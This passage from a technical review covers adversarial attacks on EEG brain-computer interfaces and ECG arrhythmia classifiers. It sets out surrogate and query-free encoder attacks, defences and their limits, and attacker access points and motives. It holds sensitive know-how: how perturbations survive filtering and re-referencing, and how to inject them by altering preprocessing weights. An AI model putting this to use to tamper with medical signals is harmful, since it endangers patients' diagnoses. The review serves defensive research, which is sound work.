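| Motor imagery | EEGNet | 60.7 | 35.3 | 46.5 | 43.7 |
| Motor imagery | DeepCNN | 55.6 | 46.9 | 45.3 | 42.5 |
| Motor imagery | ShallowCNN | 64.6 | 57.3 | 58.0 | 46.8 |

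For seven of the nine victims, the best surrogate had the same architecture as the victim. On the ERN task, which detects the brain's response to an error, a ShallowCNN surrogate barely worked against the other two networks, lowering their accuracy by less than two points. This may be because, as Zhang and Wu found on P300 data, perturbations made on ShallowCNN were spread over all frequencies, so much of their limited amplitude fell where EEGNet is less sensitive.

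Zhang and Wu's attack on EEGNet was weaker when it used a surrogate instead of the victim model, even when the surrogate was also an EEGNet. With the same amplitude limit, the white-box attack reduced the victim's balanced accuracy on P300 to 22 per cent, compared with 42 per cent for the surrogate attack. The victims in the two experiments were trained on different data, so the gap is only approximate.

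The attacker needs to query the victim only to train the surrogate. A surrogate trained with a few hundred or a few thousand queries can produce perturbations for any number of new trials, each in a fraction of a second, whereas the label-only search by Lam and colleagues needed tens of thousands of queries for each ECG. The surrogate is therefore far more suitable for attacking a live BCI. It is less attractive to someone who has to alter one ECG and get it right, because only the label-only search confirms each result with the victim. An attacker could combine the two by making several candidates on the surrogate and checking them with a handful of queries to the victim.

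The constructed trials are also synthetic rather than recorded from a brain. Jiang and colleagues don't consider this a problem because the victim model will label any input. But an attacker who buys a headset to experiment on would have to insert these trials downstream of the electrodes, which already requires some control over the digital signal.

### A public encoder in place of queries

*SW-ProxyCE*, from August 2026, needs no queries. It exploits the fact that developers now build many EEG classifiers from published encoders. An encoder is a large network that turns an EEG trial into a list of numbers, called features, that describe it. Research groups train encoders on large collections of EEG and publish them. A developer can download one and adapt it to a particular task, such as detecting seizures, with a modest amount of labelled data.

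Two common ways to adapt an encoder are linear probing, which trains only a linear classifier on the unchanged encoder's features, and full fine-tuning, which retrains the encoder as well. In both cases, an attacker can download the original encoder even if the finished model is private. The attacker in *SW-ProxyCE* has that encoder and 20 labelled trials per class for the same task, but never sees the victim model's outputs.

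The encoder can't tell the attacker which features mean "left hand" and which mean "right hand", so the method works this out from the labelled trials:

1. Run the labelled trials through the encoder to obtain their features.
2. Measure how much trials with the same label differ from one another in each direction of the feature space. Rescale the features so that directions with a lot of irrelevant variation count for less.
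3. Average the rescaled features of each class. This average, the class's prototype, represents a typical trial.
4. For the trial under attack, compute how closely its features point in the same direction as each prototype, and turn these similarities into probabilities.
5. Compute the gradient of the loss for the correct label, back through the encoder to the EEG, and take one FGSM step.

In symbols, if $z(x)$ stands for the rescaled features of trial $x$ and $p_c$ for the prototype of class $c$, the loss is

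$$L(x,y)=-\log\frac{\exp\big(\cos(z(x),p_y)\big)}{\sum_c \exp\big(\cos(z(x),p_c)\big)}.$$

Raising this loss moves the trial away from the prototype of its correct class $y$ and towards the others.

The rescaling in step 2 needs some care because a few dozen trials give poor estimates of the variation. Plain rescaling, known as whitening, divides each direction by the square root of its variance $\lambda_j$. If the variance in some direction looks small only by chance, whitening magnifies that direction far too much. *SW-ProxyCE* first pulls each estimate towards the average variance $\bar\lambda$:

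$$\tilde\lambda_j=(1-\rho)\,\lambda_j+\rho\,\bar\lambda,\qquad \rho=0.4.$$

Suppose two directions have variances of 9 and 1, which average 5. Whitening would stretch the second direction three times as much as the first. With the correction, the variances become 7.4 and 2.6, and the second direction is stretched only 1.7 times as much. On motor imagery, the correction increased the average drop in balanced accuracy from 13.6 to 20.1 percentage points.

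The tests covered imagined movements (four labels), emotions while watching films (three labels) and seizure detection (two labels). Each private model used one of three general-purpose encoders, LaBraM, Neuro-GPT or CBraMod. The perturbation could change each sample by up to a tenth of its channel's standard deviation. The table shows the share of initially correct answers that became wrong, averaged over the three encoders and two ways of splitting the data.

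| Task | Linear probing: random noise (%) | Linear probing: *SW-ProxyCE* (%) | Full fine-tuning: random noise (%) | Full fine-tuning: *SW-ProxyCE* (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor imagery | 7.3 | 78.2 | 5.0 | 40.3 |
| Emotion | 14.0 | 56.8 | 11.3 | 29.7 |
| Seizure detection | 5.5 | 44.5 | 2.1 | 12.5 |

Full fine-tuning cut the attack's success rate by at least half, presumably because it changes the features the attack relies on. On average, a fine-tuned seizure detector kept seven out of eight of its correct answers, so an attacker would have a poor chance of hiding one particular seizure. But results varied widely between encoders, with success rates ranging from 14 to 91 per cent among the fine-tuned motor imagery models.

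Fine-tuning gave hardly any protection to models built on MIRepNet, an encoder designed only for motor imagery. The attack cut their balanced accuracy from 58 to 10 per cent on people absent from the training data, and from 70 to 11 per cent on people included in it. *SW-ProxyCE* suggests that a specialised encoder keeps more of the structure that matters for the task, which also makes it more useful to an attacker. If so, developers who choose the encoder best suited to the task may also make their models easier to attack. The evidence comes from one encoder and one dataset.

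Labelled trials made the attack stronger. *SW-ProxyCE*, which uses them, lowered balanced accuracy by an average of 22.9 points across the three general-purpose encoders, compared with 5.9 for an attack that uses only the encoder and pushes the features away from their starting values. With one labelled trial per class, *SW-ProxyCE* still lowered balanced accuracy on motor imagery by 2 to 19 points, depending on the model. With 100 per class, the average drop rose to 30 points. With 20 per class, *SW-ProxyCE* also did more damage than an attack using a conventional surrogate classifier trained on the same trials.

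In the main tests, the attacker's trials came from the same dataset as the victim's training data but did not overlap with it. A real attacker might have to use EEG recorded on other equipment. *SW-ProxyCE* tested this with 74 trials per class from one person in a different motor imagery dataset, recorded with a different system and electrode arrangement. The attack lowered balanced accuracy by an average of 16.7 points, compared with 20.1 points when using only 20 trials per class from the original dataset. However, the victim's training data and the attacked trials still came from the same dataset as each other.

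The attacker also needs several things that the phrase "no queries" doesn't bring to mind:

- The attacker must know which encoder the developer used, or guess it from the few that are popular.
- The method computes its loss from the correct label of the trial under attack, which an attacker on a live BCI doesn't have. The attacker could use the most similar prototype as a guess, much as Zhang and Wu used the model's own prediction, but the preprint doesn't test this.
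- Some of the highest success rates come from tests in which the labelled trials and the attacked trials came from the same people. An attacker would need labelled EEG from the victim to match them.
- The attack changes the EEG after filtering and rescaling, in the exact form that the encoder receives. Each encoder has its own sampling rate and frequency range, and the attacker has to reproduce them and insert the change at that point.

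### Does the optimiser matter?

"Optimiser" refers to two different algorithms here. The developer uses one to train the victim, and this choice affects which network the attacker has to mislead. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) adjusts every weight in proportion to its gradient, while Adam also adapts the step size to each weight's past gradients. The attacker computes the perturbation with another algorithm, such as FGSM or PGD, which affects how closely the perturbation fits the surrogate.

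*SW-ProxyCE* ran its method with FGSM, with PGD, and with a momentum method that keeps part of the direction from earlier steps. The victims' balanced accuracy after the attack, averaged over the three general-purpose encoders, was 37.5 per cent with FGSM, 34.4 with PGD and 33.7 with momentum.

Almost all of PGD's advantage over FGSM came from the linear-probing models, where it lowered the average score from 25.5 to 20.1 per cent. On the fully fine-tuned models, the average was 49.5 per cent after FGSM and 48.6 after PGD, and PGD was sometimes the weaker attack. For example, one fine-tuned LaBraM model for motor imagery scored 37 per cent after FGSM and 40 after PGD. PGD's extra steps fit the perturbation more closely to the public encoder, which helps only to the extent that the victim model still resembles that encoder. The slower method therefore offers little benefit to an attacker who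 doesn't know much about the victim.

The effect of the developer's choice of optimizer is harder to judge. Jiang et al. and Yu et al. both trained their networks with Adam, so we can't tell from their transfer rates what would happen if the developer had used SGD. The effect of the developer's random seed is also hard to judge. The seed sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples, so two training runs on the same data usually end with different weights. *SW-ProxyCE* repeated its motor imagery attack with ten seeds, which changed only the labelled trials the attacker held. The average loss of accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.5 to 3.5 points across those seeds, but this doesn't measure the effect of the developer's seed, because the victims stayed the same.

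The nearest evidence comes from surrogates that share the victim's architecture. Jiang and colleagues attacked one EEGNet with another that was trained separately on EEG from different people, and the attack still cut balanced accuracy on P300 from 72 to 42 per cent. A different training run therefore doesn't prevent transfer. But the experiment changed the data as well as the run, and the surrogate was trained on the victim's outputs, so it can't isolate the effect of the random seed or the Adam optimiser.

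An attacker may not need to know how the developer trained the model. Zhang and colleagues expect a perturbation computed on several models at once to transfer better, because it has to exploit patterns that the models share. The attacker could train a few surrogates with different optimisers and seeds and average the loss over all of them, just as one averages it over many recordings to compute a universal perturbation.

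## How far do defences raise the attacker's costs?

Encryption or signing might stop someone from editing a recording, while the defences in this section try to keep the label correct after an edit or to flag the altered recording. Adversarial training has the best supporting evidence. It forces the attacker to make a larger change but can greatly reduce accuracy on ordinary recordings. Some other defences may look strong only because researchers tested them with attacks that weren't designed to overcome them.

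An attack is adapted to a defence if the attacker accounts for the defence when computing the perturbation. If a classifier rounds its input, for example, its output changes in jumps and the gradient between jumps is zero. Ordinary PGD then has no direction to follow, even if a small perturbation would change the label. This is called gradient masking. An attacker can often get round it by computing the gradient without the rounding step, so a test that doesn't try this can make a weak classifier look robust.

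### Training on attacked recordings

Adversarial training attacks the classifier while it is still learning. For a classifier $f_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$, the developer tries to solve

$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{|\delta_j|\le\epsilon}\;L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big).$$

The developer looks for parameters that do well (the outer minimum) even when an attacker has found the worst perturbation for each recording (the inner maximum). In practice, training alternates between perturbing the recordings with a few PGD steps and updating the parameters once.

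The toy ECG classifier shows why this can reduce ordinary accuracy. An attacker with amplitude 0.1 can shift its score by up to 0.9, which is 0.1 times the sum of the weights' absolute values. To protect a recording that is 0.5 from the threshold, training has to reduce that sum from 9 to below 5 while keeping the recording equally far from the threshold. This requires dropping weak cues, some of which help classify ordinary recordings.

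Eriksson, Schön and Ribeiro applied adversarial training to AF models in *Transferability and Adversarial Training in Automatic Classification of the Electrocardiogram* (Computing in Cardiology, 2024). After ten ordinary passes through the data, they ran ten more with ten-step PGD. Training took 40 minutes on a desktop graphics card, compared with 15 for an ordinary model. They plot the results under attack as curves, without accuracy figures. The model trained on larger perturbations withstood larger attacks but did worse on clean recordings.

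Eriksson and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on ECGs from Brazil and scored how well they separated AF from other recordings, where 1 is perfect. On clean recordings, the model trained on small perturbations scored 0.732, compared with 0.684 for the one trained on larger perturbations and 0.685 for the ordinary one. Mild adversarial training might therefore improve accuracy. But they ran their attacks before the fine-tuning, so the results don't show whether the models were still protected afterwards. The attacks used the defended model's own gradients but were of the same type as in training. A different or longer attack might be more effective.

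Wiedeman and Wang (2024), in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, report accuracies under attack for ensembles, which are groups of networks that average their outputs. They tested the ensembles on the single-lead 2017 competition data and on a 12-lead collection with nine labels. The PGD limit of 50 on the single-lead data is five times the limit Han and colleagues used.

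| Ensemble | Single lead, clean (%) | Single lead, PGD at 50 (%) | Twelve leads, clean (%) | Twelve leads, PGD at 0.05 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.8 | 2.8 | 80.3 | 13.5 |
| Decorrelated | 84.4 | 15.1 | 79.7 | 13.3 |
| Decorrelated, split by frequency | 85.6 | 5.6 | 80.3 | 8.8 |
| Adversarially trained | 83.4 | 53.3 | 58.4 | 21.8 |
| Decorrelated, adversarially trained | 80.1 | 58.6 | 58.1 | 34.0 |

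On the single-lead data, adversarial training barely reduced accuracy on unaltered recordings, and most correctly classified recordings stayed correctly classified under attack. An attacker could still mislead the classifier with a larger perturbation, but a doctor would be more likely to notice it. On the 12-lead data, adversarial training reduced accuracy on unaltered recordings by 22 points. Few hospitals would accept that many extra errors every day to guard against an attack that may never happen.

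### Adversarial training for EEG

EEG differs so much between people that a classifier often does badly on a new user. Euclidean alignment reduces the problem by transforming each person's trials so that the channels have the same average variances and correlations for everyone. Alignment-based adversarial training then trains the classifier on attacked versions of the aligned trials. *SAFE* (Jia, Chen and Wu, 2026) credits this method with improving accuracy on both clean and attacked EEG.

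*SAFE* builds on the same idea. It aligns each person's EEG, trains on single-step attacks, and perturbs the network's weights during training. It also uses federated learning, which keeps each person's EEG on their own device, and rescales the network's internal signals for each small batch of trials. The table shows balanced accuracy on people whose EEG was not in the training data, averaged over three attacks in the white-box column and two in the query column.

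| Task | Defence | Clean (%) | White-box attacks (%) | Query attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six imagined movements | Alignment only | 35.5 | 10.3 | 26.2 |
| Six imagined movements | Alignment and batch rescaling | 42.3 | 12.9 | 40.9 |
| Six imagined movements | Full *SAFE* | 41.9 | 27.8 | 41.3 |
| Response to a target | Alignment only | 77.2 | 67.0 | 69.6 |
| Response to a target | Alignment and batch rescaling | 81.2 | 71.0 | 79.5 |
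| Response to a target | Full *SAFE* | 81.6 | 75.1 | 80.4 |

Adversarial training sometimes lowered clean accuracy. When Jia and colleagues used plain adversarial training on aligned EEG pooled from all participants, clean accuracy fell from 38.9 to 29.3 per cent on the six-movement task but stayed at about 51 per cent on a four-movement task.

The white-box tests are fairly convincing because they include AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that combines gradients with queries. The query results are less convincing because the query attacks missed harmful perturbations that existed. With batch rescaling alone, they barely lowered accuracy on the six movements, while the white-box attacks pushed it below the 17 per cent expected from guessing, with smaller perturbations. The query attacks may have failed because the label for each trial depends on the other seven trials in its batch,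 which could confuse the search. An attacker who computes perturbations on a surrogate model wouldn't have that problem, and Jia and colleagues did not test such an attack.

Batches of eight also make live use harder. A movement trial lasts four seconds, so the system would have to collect 32 seconds of EEG before its first classification, or reuse the user's earlier trials.

### Networks with different weaknesses

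An ensemble protects against an attack only if its members have different weaknesses, but networks trained separately on the same data tend to have the same ones. Wiedeman and Wang tried two ways to prevent this.

The first is decorrelation. During training, a linear regression tries to predict one network's internal features from another's. If $SS_{\text{total}}$ is the variation in the second network's features and $SS_{\text{res}}$ is the part that the regression fails to predict, training adds the penalty

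$$\log SS_{\text{total}}-\log SS_{\text{res}}.$$

The penalty is $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ if the regression predicts 90 per cent of the variation, but only about 0.1 if it predicts 10 per cent. It therefore pushes the networks towards classifying ECGs correctly using different features. The penalty added about 10 minutes to the roughly 350 that each network took to train.

The second method splits each ECG by frequency and gives different bands to different networks.

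The PGD attack targeted all members of the ensemble at once. Decorrelation raised accuracy under attack from 2.8 to 15.1 per cent on single-lead ECGs but had no effect on 12-lead ones. Adding the frequency split lowered accuracy under attack. An attacker with a copy of the whole ensemble can evidently find one perturbation that misleads most of its members, but this might be harder with a copy of only one member.

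The combination did better at showing when the ensemble might be wrong. Suppose one network gives AF a probability of 99 per cent and another gives "normal" 99 per cent. Their average is 50–50, the same as for two undecided networks. Wiedeman and Wang's uncertainty score separates the two cases by subtracting the members' average uncertainty from the uncertainty of their average output, so it is high when confident members disagree.

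At the PGD limit of 50, the decorrelated, frequency-split ensemble flagged 68 per cent of its errors as uncertain, averaged over all possible thresholds, compared with 16 per cent for the ordinary ensemble. A clinic could send flagged recordings to a doctor, but this would take up the doctor's time and wouldn't help people whose consumer devices have no doctor to review the recordings. The 68 per cent may also overstate the protection, because PGD is designed only to produce a wrong label. An attacker who knew about the uncertainty score could also try to make the ensemble's members agree on that label.

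### A vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of a recording, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. A perturbation much smaller than the noise can't change the vote much, which gives a mathematical guarantee. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning label gets a share $p$ of the votes, more than half, then no perturbation can change the result if its total size satisfies

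$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In practice, the developer estimates a cautious lower limit for $p$ from a finite number of copies.

The guarantee covers every attack within that size, including attacks adapted to the defence. But ECG attacks can be large by this measure, because small changes to 9,000 samples add up. Lam and colleagues' label-only attack ended at an average distance of 10.9 from the original. Even with 99 per cent of the votes, for which $\Phi^{-1}(p)\approx 2.33$, covering that distance would take noise with a standard deviation of $10.9/2.33\approx 4.7$ times the recording's own, leaving hardly any of the ECG to classify.

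The method also delays each prediction. If one classification takes 1 to 10 milliseconds, 1,000 copies processed one after another take 1 to 10 seconds. The delay hardly matters for a stored ECG but is too long for a speller with a 1.25-second window. A graphics processor could shorten it by classifying many copies together.

*CPR*, the December 2025 preprint, claims to match randomised smoothing while running the classifier only once. It trains one encoder to describe the waves of the heartbeat and another to describe the background, using a mask that marks where the waves are. The diagnosis is meant to depend only on the heartbeat description. The table gives F1 scores before and after a smoothed attack like the one Han and colleagues designed. An F1 score combines missed diagnoses and false alarms into one number with a maximum of 1.

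| Defence | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.796 | 0.532 |
| Median filter | 0.796 | 0.541 |
| CardioDefense (removes noise) | 0.801 | 0.384 |
| Randomised smoothing | 0.802 | 0.632 |
| *CPR* | 0.793 | 0.632 |
| Adversarial training on the same attack | 0.795 | 0.712 |

*CPR* and randomised smoothing did equally well against this attack. This does not establish the preprint's claim that *CPR* matches the "certified robustness" of smoothing, because an F1 score under one attack is not a guarantee against all attacks. The preprint's proof covers only perturbations entirely outside the heartbeat's waves, but an attacker can alter the waves too. The proof also assumes that training can set the weights for the background to zero separately from those for the waves, whereas a convolutional network uses the same weights at every point in the recording.

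The preprint doesn't say whether the attack was adapted to *CPR* or to the noise in randomised smoothing, so both scores may overstate protection. Adversarial training scored highest, partly because the model was trained on the same attack used in the test. *CPR* dismisses adversarial training as requiring too much computation, but Eriksson and colleagues needed only 40 minutes for it on the same ECG collection, and it doesn't slow down prediction.

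### What a certificate covers

In July 2026, Bindra tested a different kind of certificate on EEG decoders. It uses a Lipschitz constant $L$, which limits how fast a network's outputs can change, so a perturbation of size at most $\epsilon$ can move the outputs by at most $L\epsilon$. For EEGNet, the certificate held for all nine people at every attack size, including the one that cut accuracy by 25.7 percentage points.

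There is no contradiction, because the certificate limits how far the outputs can move but doesn't guarantee that the label stays the same. Suppose $L$ is 100 and $\epsilon$ is 0.25. The outputs can then move by up to 25, so if the correct label leads by only 2, another label can overtake it. Bindra's stricter test, which does guarantee the label, requires a lead of about $\sqrt{2}\,L\epsilon$, or 35 in this example. No trial passed that test at any attack size above zero.

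The stricter test would therefore have shown a developer that the decoder had no guarantee. Bindra computed $L$ by multiplying the limits for each layer, which gives a much larger number than necessary, so a tighter calculation might certify some trials. The result is a reason to distrust certificates that don't mention the label, but it doesn't show that useful certificates for EEG are impossible.

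A developer can also build the limit into the network. Chen, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of ECG Classification Based on Lipschitz Constraints*, limited $L$ to 1 in the final part of an ECG classifier and added adversarial training. On 12-lead ECGs, accuracy was 84.9 per cent both without an attack and under PGD with changes of up to 0.01. A momentum attack with changes of the same size lowered it to 61.3 per cent, while PGD with changes of up to 0.1 lowered it only to 74.7 per cent. PGD was probably getting stuck, so the high PGD scores overstate the protection. The classifier's earlier layers did not limit $L$, so the design doesn't guarantee anything about changes to the ECG itself.

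### Detecting altered EEG trials

A detector leaves the classifier alone and tries to reject altered trials. Chen and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, compared three:

- Bayesian uncertainty repeats the classification with parts of the network randomly switched off and measures how much the outputs vary.
- Local intrinsic dimensionality examines how a trial's distances to its nearest neighbours are spread out.
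- The Mahalanobis detector measures how far a trial's internal features are from those typical of each label.

Each detector's score is the probability that it ranks a random altered trial as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing gives 50 per cent. On the task of recognising the brain's response to an error, the best detector for each network scored between 97 and 99.8 per cent against PGD. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that works, was harder to catch, with best scores of 72 to 82 per cent on motor imagery. Attacks made on a surrogate model were harder still, and the best overall detector scored between 57 and 87 per cent against them.

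Detectors also performed poorly against attacks they had not been trained on. After training on FGSM examples, the uncertainty detector scored 23 to 31 per cent against Carlini–Wagner on the error task, so it usually ranked clean trials as more suspicious than attacked ones.

Chen and Wu's evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that detectors recognise strong white-box attacks so easily that classifiers needn't fully withstand them. None of the attacks was designed to evade the detectors, so even the best scores may overstate protection. They also cite image research in which attackers bypassed ten detection methods.

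False alarms are the main drawback for the user. The P300 speller classifies up to 180 flashes for each character. A detector that wrongly rejected 5 per cent of clean responses would discard about nine of those 180, and the speller would have to repeat those flashes or choose the character from less evidence.

### Rounding and filtering

Rounding a network's numbers to 8 bits is an ordinary engineering choice that could protect a classifier by accident, but it did not protect EEGNet in Rehman and Shafique's September 2026 tests. They adapted their attack to use a simulation of the rounded network that still had usable gradients. To check for gradient masking, they also computed perturbations on the full-precision network and tried them on the rounded one. Accuracy fell to 22.8 per cent, almost the same as the 22.6 per cent from attacking the rounded network directly.

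Deleting half of a network's connections helped slightly against an attacker who had only the original network. Perturbations made on the original did about 96 per cent as much damage to the smaller EEGNet as a direct attack, and about 90 per cent as much to the smaller ShallowConvNet. Deleting 70 per cent of the connections reduced EEGNet's accuracy on clean signals to 26 per cent, and guessing would give 25. Rounding made ShallowConvNet 26 per cent faster on the small computer board but doubled EEGNet's prediction time, because part of EEGNet still ran at full precision.

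Filtering adds almost no work, since ECG and EEG systems already do it, and it can remove the jagged perturbations that plain PGD produces, but smooth perturbations mostly pass through. The median filter in the *CPR* comparison replaces each sample with the middle value of its neighbourhood, which removes isolated spikes but preserves slow waves. The filter raised the F1 score under attack by only 0.009, far less than the variation between runs. An attacker can also adapt to a known filter. *ECGadv* included one in its optimisation, and its perturbations still succeeded at least 97 per cent of the time.

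None of this matters to an attacker who can add the perturbation after the filter, as Rehman and Shafique did, but an attacker who alters the recording on its way from the sensor still needs a change that survives the filter.

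## Who could alter the digital signal, and what would they gain?

Anyone who controls the recording device, the phone, the upload, the archive or the classifier's software could change a recording before the classifier reads it. Patients, hospital staff and manufacturers already have some of this access, while an outsider would have to break in. But most of them could get what they want more simply, for example by submitting someone else's ECG or typing a false diagnosis. A computed perturbation has an advantage over these methods mainly when software checks the ECG and compares it with the patient's earlier ones, and no doctor reads it again.

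### Where the numbers could change

The recording device turns the voltage into numbers, so whoever controls its firmware (its built-in software) controls the data that every later step receives. Bagley and colleagues warn that an attacker could replace the firmware during manufacture, during distribution or through a routine update, and that the replacement could survive a factory reset.

One hospital monitor, the Contec CMS8000, already had such a weakness. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) analysed three versions of its firmware and reported in *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* that all three contained a hidden function with a fixed internet address. (A backdoor here is a secret way into a device, not a trigger hidden in training data.) CISA's *ICS Medical Advisory* on the same monitor rates the flaws 9.3 out of 10 and says that an attacker could remotely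 run code on every vulnerable monitor on a shared network at once. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued its own warning in January 2025, *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed*, which now also refers hospitals to a patch. Someone who can run code on a monitor can probably alter its waveforms, but would first have to work out how the monitor stores and sends them.

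Some consumer devices, such as the AliveCor recorder, rely on a phone to digitise the signal. The phone's owner, or malware with enough control over the phone, could alter the file before the app uploads it.

Chen and colleagues imagine a hacker who intercepts recordings on their way from a wearable patch or home monitor to a cloud service. A 2018 case involving the MyCareLink, a home monitor for people with implanted heart devices, shows what that might take. The monitor sends data to Medtronic's CareLink network. CISA's *Medtronic MyCareLink 24950 Patient Monitor* reports that someone with physical access to a monitor could recover its login credentials and, with some details of the patient's implant, use them to upload invalid data to the network. CISA judged that this took a high level of skill and knew of no public exploits. Medtronic changed its servers in response.

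The official records of the case are still being updated. CISA (2026) announced an update to the advisory on 7 May 2026, and NIST's *CVE-2018-10626*, the entry for the upload flaw in the US vulnerability database, changed on 19 May. CISA's *Medtronic MyCareLink Patient Monitor*, from 2025, lists further flaws in the same monitor, including an empty password, that could let an attacker manipulate how it works. Exploiting the upload flaw would be close to the delivery step of a digital evasion attack, but the attacker would still need a file in the right format and a perturbation that misleads whatever software reads it.

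An attacker has plenty of time to alter a recording once it reaches a hospital or company archive. Staff with permission to correct or replace files could alter it without breaking into the system. Detection depends on whether the archive keeps the original version and a log of changes.

### The jamming module

Most of the EEG studies place the attacker between preprocessing and the classifier. Zhang and Wu call the attacker's tool a "jamming module". It receives a preprocessed trial $x$, computes a perturbation $\delta$, and passes $x+\delta$ to the classifier. In the experiments, the module is a function in the researchers' own program.

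This position helps the attacker because the perturbation is not filtered and the trial is already in the form the classifier expects. Zhang and Wu consider the module realistic because many BCIs send preprocessed EEG from the headset to a computer, phone or cloud service. They suggest attaching it to the transmitter or the receiver. That would not work if the headset sent raw EEG and a single program on the computer did everything else.

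Wu's own group later raised this objection. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces Are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks*, describe the group's earlier evasion attacks as "theoretically important, but very difficult to implement in practice". They propose a backdoor attack instead and give three reasons against the jamming module:

1. A real BCI may integrate preprocessing and classification, which leaves no gap for the module.
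2. The attacker needs to know when a trial starts in order to line up the perturbation with it, and this is very hard to find out.
3. Each channel needs its own perturbation, which is hard to add in a real system.

How much these reasons matter depends on where the attacker gains access. Someone who adds a signal to a cable or radio link may face all three. Someone who controls the program that runs the BCI can insert code between any two steps. That code receives each complete trial and can add a different number to each of 32 channels as easily as it can add the same number to all of them. This is the easiest place to deliver an evasion attack, but an attacker with that much control has the least need for one, because they could also change the letter or the wheelchair command directly.

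The objection about timing was also partly out of date in 2020, because Liu and colleagues had already made universal perturbations that worked at random positions in a trial. The 2020 paper doesn't include that work among the earlier attacks it criticises. But Liu and colleagues still assumed a jamming module.

An attacker who can reach only the raw EEG also has to deal with re-referencing, in which many systems subtract the average of all channels from each one. If the attacker adds 4 microvolts to every channel of a 32-channel recording, the average also rises by 4 microvolts, and the subtraction removes the perturbation. If the attacker adds 4 microvolts to only eight channels, the average rises by 1 microvolt, so those eight keep 3 microvolts of the change and the other 24 shift by −1 microvolt. In a 2020 paper, Meng and colleagues recommend this kind of partial change for their backdoor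 signal, and the same arithmetic applies to an evasion attack.

Meng and colleagues (2024) claim that their adversarial filters don't need the jamming module. If the preprocessing already mixes the channels with a table of weights $S$, the attacker can replace $S$ with the product $WS$, where $W$ is the adversarial filter. The product has the same size as $S$, so the program runs the same steps as before, with no added delay. The attacker still needs write access to the table, but changing a settings file may be easier than inserting new code.

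### Who would want to do this?

Chen and colleagues suggest that a cardiologist might alter a digital ECG to get money by fooling an insurance company's checking system, and that a hacker might intercept uploads and alter them "for fun or profit". *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* considers a future system in which wearable devices send ECGs to a central classifier and healthcare providers act on the results. It names patients, hospital staff, device manufacturers, and outside organisations such as insurers and pharmacies as possible attackers.

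The study's planned attack involved tampering with the device's hardware, but the motives would be the same for a digital attack. The motives and most of the access details in the table come from these two works, while the time available and the risk of discovery are mostly inferred from that access.

| Attacker | Motive | Access | Knowledge of the model | Time | Risk of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
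| Patient | Avoid paying for treatment by hiding an arrhythmia | Own device and phone | Black-box, with public ECG data for a surrogate | Days, for a stored ECG | Low at home, higher if a doctor repeats the ECG |
| Hospital staff | Charge for unnecessary procedures | Devices and patient files | White-box with inside information, otherwise black-box | Days, for a stored ECG | Colleagues, access logs and audits |
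| Manufacturer | Share the profits with a hospital | Firmware of every device it makes | White-box for its own classifier | Months | Low for each device, but one discovery exposes them all |
| Insurer or pharmacy | Profit from a particular diagnosis | Files it receives, rarely the device | White-box only for its own software | Days | Accomplices who talk, and audits |
| Outside intruder | Money or amusement | Whatever they can break into | Usually black-box | Days for an archive, seconds for a live signal | Security logs |

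The study assumes that developers keep their models' parameters secret. It expects that anyone could try a black-box attack, since ECG datasets are public, but its own white-box attack had only limited success on real hardware. It therefore considers hospital staff the most likely attackers, because they handle the devices and might learn how the classifier works. Staff are also the people who would normally notice an odd trace.

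According to the study, insurers and pharmacies may have the most to gain but have little access to the device, so they would need an accomplice. Device access matters less for a digital attack, since an insurer may already hold the signal file. The study also notes that attackers could work together. For example, a manufacturer could supply the access and a hospital could collect the fees.

### Simpler uses of the same access

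A patient who doesn't want to pay for treatment can decline it, so faking a normal ECG makes sense only if someone else will act on the result, such as an insurer setting a premium. Even then, a healthy friend could hold the electrodes instead, which requires no computation.

Hospital staff who want to bill for an unnecessary procedure don't need to fool a neural network, because they can record a false diagnosis. Chen and colleagues cite a news report about a cardiologist convicted of billing fraud as evidence that the motive is real.

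A manufacturer that also runs the classifier can make it output any label. Perturbing the signal is useful to the manufacturer only if another company runs the classifier and the manufacturer controls only the signal. An insurer with its own software can refuse a claim or make its checks stricter, which is less risky than forging a medical record.

Instead of altering the signal, an intruder who wants money can use ransomware, an established method that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Bagley and colleagues cite more than 4,700 confirmed ransomware attacks across all industries from January to September 2025. An intruder who wants to harm a particular patient may be able to change the reported result, provided the system that holds the result is no better protected than the ECG.

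A perturbation has one advantage over these shortcuts, which is that rerunning the classifier on the stored signal gives the same wrong label. By contrast, if a doctor writes "AF" on a normal ECG, the insurer can run a classifier on the recording and get "normal". If an intruder changes a wheelchair command, an investigator can rerun the decoder on the logged EEG and get a different command.

The next table shows which checks would reveal each of three kinds of ECG fraud. The digital signature in the last row is a code that the recording device computes from the recording and a secret key.

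| Check | False diagnosis on a genuine ECG | Another person's ECG | ECG with a computed perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier reads the ECG again | Yes | No | No, if the attack works on that classifier |
| Software compares it with the patient's earlier ECGs | No | Probably | Probably not |
| A doctor reads the ECG again | Yes | No | Probably |
| Software verifies the device's signature | No | Yes for a swapped file, if the signature covers the patient's identity; no if the other person wore the device | Yes, if the attacker changed the ECG after the device signed it |

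The second row reflects Chen and colleagues' argument that a comparison with earlier recordings would expose a swapped ECG but not a small perturbation. Such a comparison looks feasible because Bagley and colleagues cite research in which newer machine-learning methods identified people from supposedly anonymous ECGs with high accuracy.

But the argument also requires the earlier recordings to be genuine. A patient whose friend wore the device from the start would pass every later comparison. Illness can also change an ECG, so a very strict check would reject some honest patients just when they need a diagnosis.

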